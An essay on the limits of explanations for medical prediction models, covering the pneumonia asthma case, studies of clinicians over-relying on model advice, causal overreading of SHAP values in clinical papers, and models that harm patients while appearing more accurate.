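Other parts of the model are harder to interpret. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lower the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients get earlier or more aggressive care too, but they recommend investigating before changing the model. The predicted risk jumps at age 67, perhaps because retirement changes people's health insurance or activity, or because of a quirk in the data. The predicted risk is also lower for patients without a recorded result for one common blood test, presumably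 because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. If a hospital started testing everyone, that pattern could disappear.

An expert can edit the model by setting asthma's contribution to zero or making it positive. This is an advantage over a neural network. However, the data don't show how large the new contribution should be, because they include no asthmatic patients who stayed at home. Setting it to zero stops the model from treating asthma as protective, but leaves out the extra risk that asthmatic patients would face at home. Deleting the feature and retraining might not work either, since the model could then learn part of the same pattern from wheezing or chronic lung disease. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing features can change the curves for the others, and that it is a mistake to interpret the curves causally just because they are easy to read.

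Choosing a transparent model ensures that the explanation matches how the model makes its predictions, but it doesn't make the model a more accurate account of what causes patients' outcomes.

### Three uses of an explanation

People in medicine use explanations for different purposes, and an explanation that is good enough for one may be useless for another.

| Use | Example | What the user needs |
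|---|---|---|
| Finding a fault in the model | "Does anything in this model look dangerous?" | A true dependence claim, such as "asthma lowers the predicted risk", and the medical knowledge to see why it matters |
| Deciding whether to rely on one prediction | "The model gives her a 6% risk. Should I believe it?" | An association claim about how often such predictions turn out right for patients like her |
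| Choosing a treatment | "Should she go home?" | A causal claim about her risk at home and in hospital |

A post-hoc explanation is best suited to the first use, if it is faithful to the model. For the second, it can sometimes reveal a reason to doubt the prediction, such as a wrongly entered age. But a prediction can be wrong even when the features behind it look sensible, so finding no obvious problem is only weak evidence that the prediction is right.

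For the third use, even a perfectly faithful explanation can mislead. Caruana and colleagues also trained a readable model on 195,901 hospital patients to predict who would return within 30 days. One patient had a predicted risk of 93%, and the six largest contributions to it all came from drugs, including several for treating cancer. A doctor would not stop chemotherapy to lower this score. The doses suggested to Caruana and colleagues that the patient had a cancer that was responding poorly to treatment. They stress that the model does not contain this causal explanation and that experts have to infer it.

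### Whether explanations help doctors notice wrong predictions

Many experiments measure whether doctors make better decisions when a prediction comes with an explanation. Average accuracy can improve even if the explanation doesn't help doctors notice the model's errors. Suppose a doctor and a model disagree about 100 patients, and the model is right about 70 of them and the doctor about the other 30. If the doctor follows the model in a random half of these cases, she will be right about 50 patients on average. If explanations lead her to follow it in a random 70%, she will be right about 58. But she is no better at telling good advice from bad, and she now follows wrong advice about 21 patients instead of 15.

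We therefore need to know what doctors do when the model is wrong. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases each from scans and a short description. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from the language model GPT-4: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

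Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than radiologists working alone and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors.

Their other results make this doubtful. Radiologists followed the step-by-step advice 30.4% of the time when its diagnosis and reasoning were both wrong, and the single diagnosis 30.6% of the time in the equivalent cases, so the reasoning did not seem to expose the errors. The step-by-step advice was also right more often (80% of cases, compared with 75%). Its advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at cases where all three kinds of advice were right or all three were wrong. The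 list of five diagnoses had the worst effect. When its first suggestion and the reasons for it were wrong, radiologists still adopted that suggestion in 80% of cases.

References to medical sources can have a similar effect. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model's help. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician switched to the model's answer 34% of the time if none of its citations seemed to support it and 77% if at least one did. But physicians also rejected only 35% of wrong answers that seemed to have a supporting citation, compared with 92% of those that didn't. The physicians themselves judged whether a citation supported an answer, so some of the difference may arise because wrong answers that seemed supported were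 more plausible to begin with.

Explanations of image models have had smaller effects on average. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The explanations compared parts of each image with images from the training data. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of neurosurgeons who saw heat maps on brain scans. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* tested explanations of skin cancer predictions.

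| Participants | Measure | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 clinicians | Average error in fetal age | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| 35 neurosurgeons | Accuracy | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| 76 dermatologists | Accuracy, averaged over patients with and without melanoma | 79.9% | 82.7% |

Only the dermatologists' improvement was statistically significant. In the other two studies, the predictions made a bigger difference than the explanations, reducing the clinicians' error from 23.5 days to 15.7 and raising the neurosurgeons' accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%.

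The averages also hide large differences between people. With explanations, 34 of the dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. Some of Nicolson's clinicians also did worse, and nothing the researchers knew about them beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit. The clinicians became slightly more confident with explanations, but their estimates did not improve significantly, though a study of ten people could easily miss a modest benefit. The task was also unusual, because clinicians normally estimate a fetus's age from measurements, not by eye. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so most of the clinicians would have done better by copying its estimates.

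In some studies, the effect of explanations seems to depend on the user's experience. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites research by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations and experts did not gain significantly. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin conditions in which explanations made lay people more likely to accept a model's advice uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Less experienced users may therefore have the most to gain from explanations but also be the least able to check them.

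In a 2023 study of 457 clinicians by Jabbour and colleagues, biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points when shown without explanations and by 9.1 points when shown with them. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point drop in arguing that transparency can be counterproductive. This overstates the harm of explanations, because the biased predictions caused the drop and the explanations failed to prevent it.

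A hospital that wants doctors to catch a model's errors may do better to change how the doctors use the model. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* describes a 2021 experiment in which people often accepted wrong suggestions unless the software made them stop and think. A hospital's software could do this by, for example, asking doctors to enter a diagnosis before showing them the model's.

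### Causal language in clinical papers

Clinical researchers often know that SHAP does not identify causes, but some use causal language anyway. In *Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes*, Abegaz and Frietze (2026) studied people taking GLP-1 drugs (diabetes and obesity treatments such as semaglutide). They warn several times against reading SHAP values as evidence of causes, but their conclusion calls body measurements "central determinants of weight improvement" and lists the duration of diabetes among the "key drivers" of blood sugar control.

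The model's most influential features for weight improvement were body mass index (BMI) and body weight at the start of treatment. Patients with lower values were more likely to improve, and Abegaz and Frietze suggest that these patients have healthier metabolisms and so respond better to the drugs. A simpler explanation is that the study counted patients as improved if their BMI was below 30 at follow-up. Someone who starts at 31 has to lose a little over 3% of their weight to get there, while someone who starts at 40 has to lose more than 25%.

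Abegaz and Frietze tested how much the definition of improvement mattered by instead counting patients as improved if they lost at least 5% of their weight. The best models' ability to tell a patient who improved from one who did not fell from 94% to 72%. Removing starting BMI from the original model lowered the figure only to 90%, and they concluded that arithmetic did not fully explain the result. That may be right, but starting weight was also among the features and carries much of the same information.

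Everyone in the study took a GLP-1 drug, so the data cannot show which patients benefit most from taking one. Some patients who improved might have improved without it. To find out who benefits, researchers would need to compare similar patients who did and did not take the drug, either in an experiment or by adjusting for confounders.

Guidance for researchers can also appear inconsistent. Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026) write in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* that interpretability "can transform statistical predictions into clinical insights". In the same section, they say that SHAP values are not evidence of causal effects and may reflect confounding or faults in the data. The two statements are compatible if an "insight" is only a question to investigate, but a hurried reader may take it for a finding.

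They also recommend rejecting a model if its explanations depend mainly on features without a plausible biological or clinical mechanism. This check would probably have flagged asthma, because the pattern is surprising. It is less useful when a pattern looks reasonable, because people can usually think of a mechanism, as the metabolic story about BMI shows. It could also lead to rejecting models that rely on good predictors. For example, a missing blood test doesn't protect anyone from pneumonia, but it can help identify patients whom doctors considered healthy.

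The word "actionable" also needs care. Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, aim to give "clinically actionable explanations" of a model that predicts whether fertility treatment will lead to a birth. The two most important features were the woman's age, which nobody can change, and a five-level score called embryo quality. That score combines the number of embryos transferred with the number of high-quality ones, and only patients who received two embryos can reach the top two levels. A high SHAP value for the score is therefore not evidence that doctors should transfer two embryos. The SHAP value could reasonably be used to help a couple understand why their predicted chance is high or low.

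### Explanation or validation

Several critics think medicine should rely less on explanations and more on testing. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that doctors cannot use current methods to decide whether to trust a prediction about a particular patient. A heat map may show which part of an X-ray influenced a model, but not what in that part influenced it. Doctors tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked for themselves. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thoroughly validating models instead, on new patients from the same hospital and on patients from elsewhere.

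Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) that a simplified imitation of a model gives doctors a false sense of understanding. They want regulators to ask for evidence that a system is safe and effective, including from clinical trials where appropriate.

*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) points out that doctors have always used treatments they could not explain. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and it is still unclear why lithium stabilizes mood. London argues that if careful tests show an opaque system is more accurate than a transparent one, insisting on the transparent one could harm patients.

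The comparison with aspirin is a good one, but it supports testing a model by using it and observing the results. We know that aspirin works because researchers gave it to people and observed what happened. Measuring a model's accuracy on old records is different, because nobody acts on the predictions. The pneumonia models passed that sort of test while containing a pattern that could have killed people. In his talk *Transparent ML* (2017), Caruana imagined a model with excellent accuracy on test data from a million patients. He said it would still not be safe to use until an expert could understand and edit it.

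The use of a model can be tested in a trial, as aspirin was. Cooper and colleagues suggested giving a random selection of clinicians access to a pneumonia model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. If the first group of patients did at least as well and more of them stayed at home, that would be good evidence for the model, even if no one could explain it. But reading the rules revealed the danger to asthmatic patients before anyone was at risk, whereas a trial would reveal it only after some of them had been harmed, and might miss it if few of them took part.

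The strongest reason for keeping explanations is that they can help developers find faults and audit a system. Critics largely accept this. Ghassemi and her co-authors agree that explanation methods have these uses, but they object to using them to justify decisions about individual patients.

Explanations can also help people contest a decision. If a doctor sees that a model recommended sending a patient home partly because she has asthma, the doctor can object immediately. A report that the model is right about 98.5% of low-risk patients would not reveal this problem. The patient could also discover from the explanation that her record is wrong. But these benefits depend on somebody noticing the problem, and the experiments with radiologists and physicians suggest that people often don't. A hospital should therefore still test the model and treat explanations as an extra safeguard.

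In practice, many models have neither explanations nor validation. Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 169 studies of models for kidney disease in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*. Only 16 used an explicit explanation method. Only 12 checked calibration, which is whether, for example, about 10% of the patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome. Seventeen tested the model on patients from another place or institution, and four used an entirely independent group of patients. Suleiman and colleagues judged the evaluation to be at high risk of bias in 164 of the studies. They add that using SHAP or LIME does not by itself show that an explanation is useful for making decisions.

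### Accurate predictions that do harm

If a hospital had sent asthmatic patients home, more of them would have died than the model predicted, and the danger would eventually have become visible. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam et al., 2025) describes a worse situation, in which a model harms patients and the harm makes the model look more accurate.

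One of their examples is about radiotherapy for cancer. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with fast-growing tumors and 100 with slow-growing ones, and in the past everybody got radiotherapy. The hospital trains a model to predict survival and then decides to spare patients the burden of treatment if their predicted chance is below 50%. The numbers here are invented:

| Tumor | Survival with radiotherapy | Survival without it | Model's prediction | Survival after the hospital starts using the model |
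|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing | 40% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Slow-growing | 70% | 60% | 70% | 70% |

The model's predictions were exactly right for past patients. But the hospital now withholds radiotherapy from the patients who benefit from it most, and 30 more of them die.

A common check would not reveal the problem. Before the change, when a patient who survived was compared with one who died, the model gave the survivor the higher prediction 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Afterwards the figure is 81%, because the patients with low predictions now do even worse. A hospital that monitored only this figure would conclude that its model had improved.

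Checking calibration would reveal that something had changed, since the model predicts 40% survival for patients of whom only 10% now survive. But a well-calibrated model is not necessarily useful. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, patients with any given prediction do as well on average as they did before, so the model has not improved their outcomes.

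Post-hoc explanations would not prevent the harm and might make it more likely. A SHAP chart would correctly show that fast tumor growth lowers the predicted chance of survival. Unlike the asthma rule, this explanation would look medically sound to doctors, because fast-growing tumors really are more dangerous. The chart could therefore make withholding treatment seem reasonable.

To decide who should get radiotherapy, the hospital has to estimate each patient's chance of survival with and without it. In the example, treatment adds 30 percentage points for patients with fast-growing tumors and 10 for the others. The hospital could not calculate either figure from its old records, because everyone in them had been treated.
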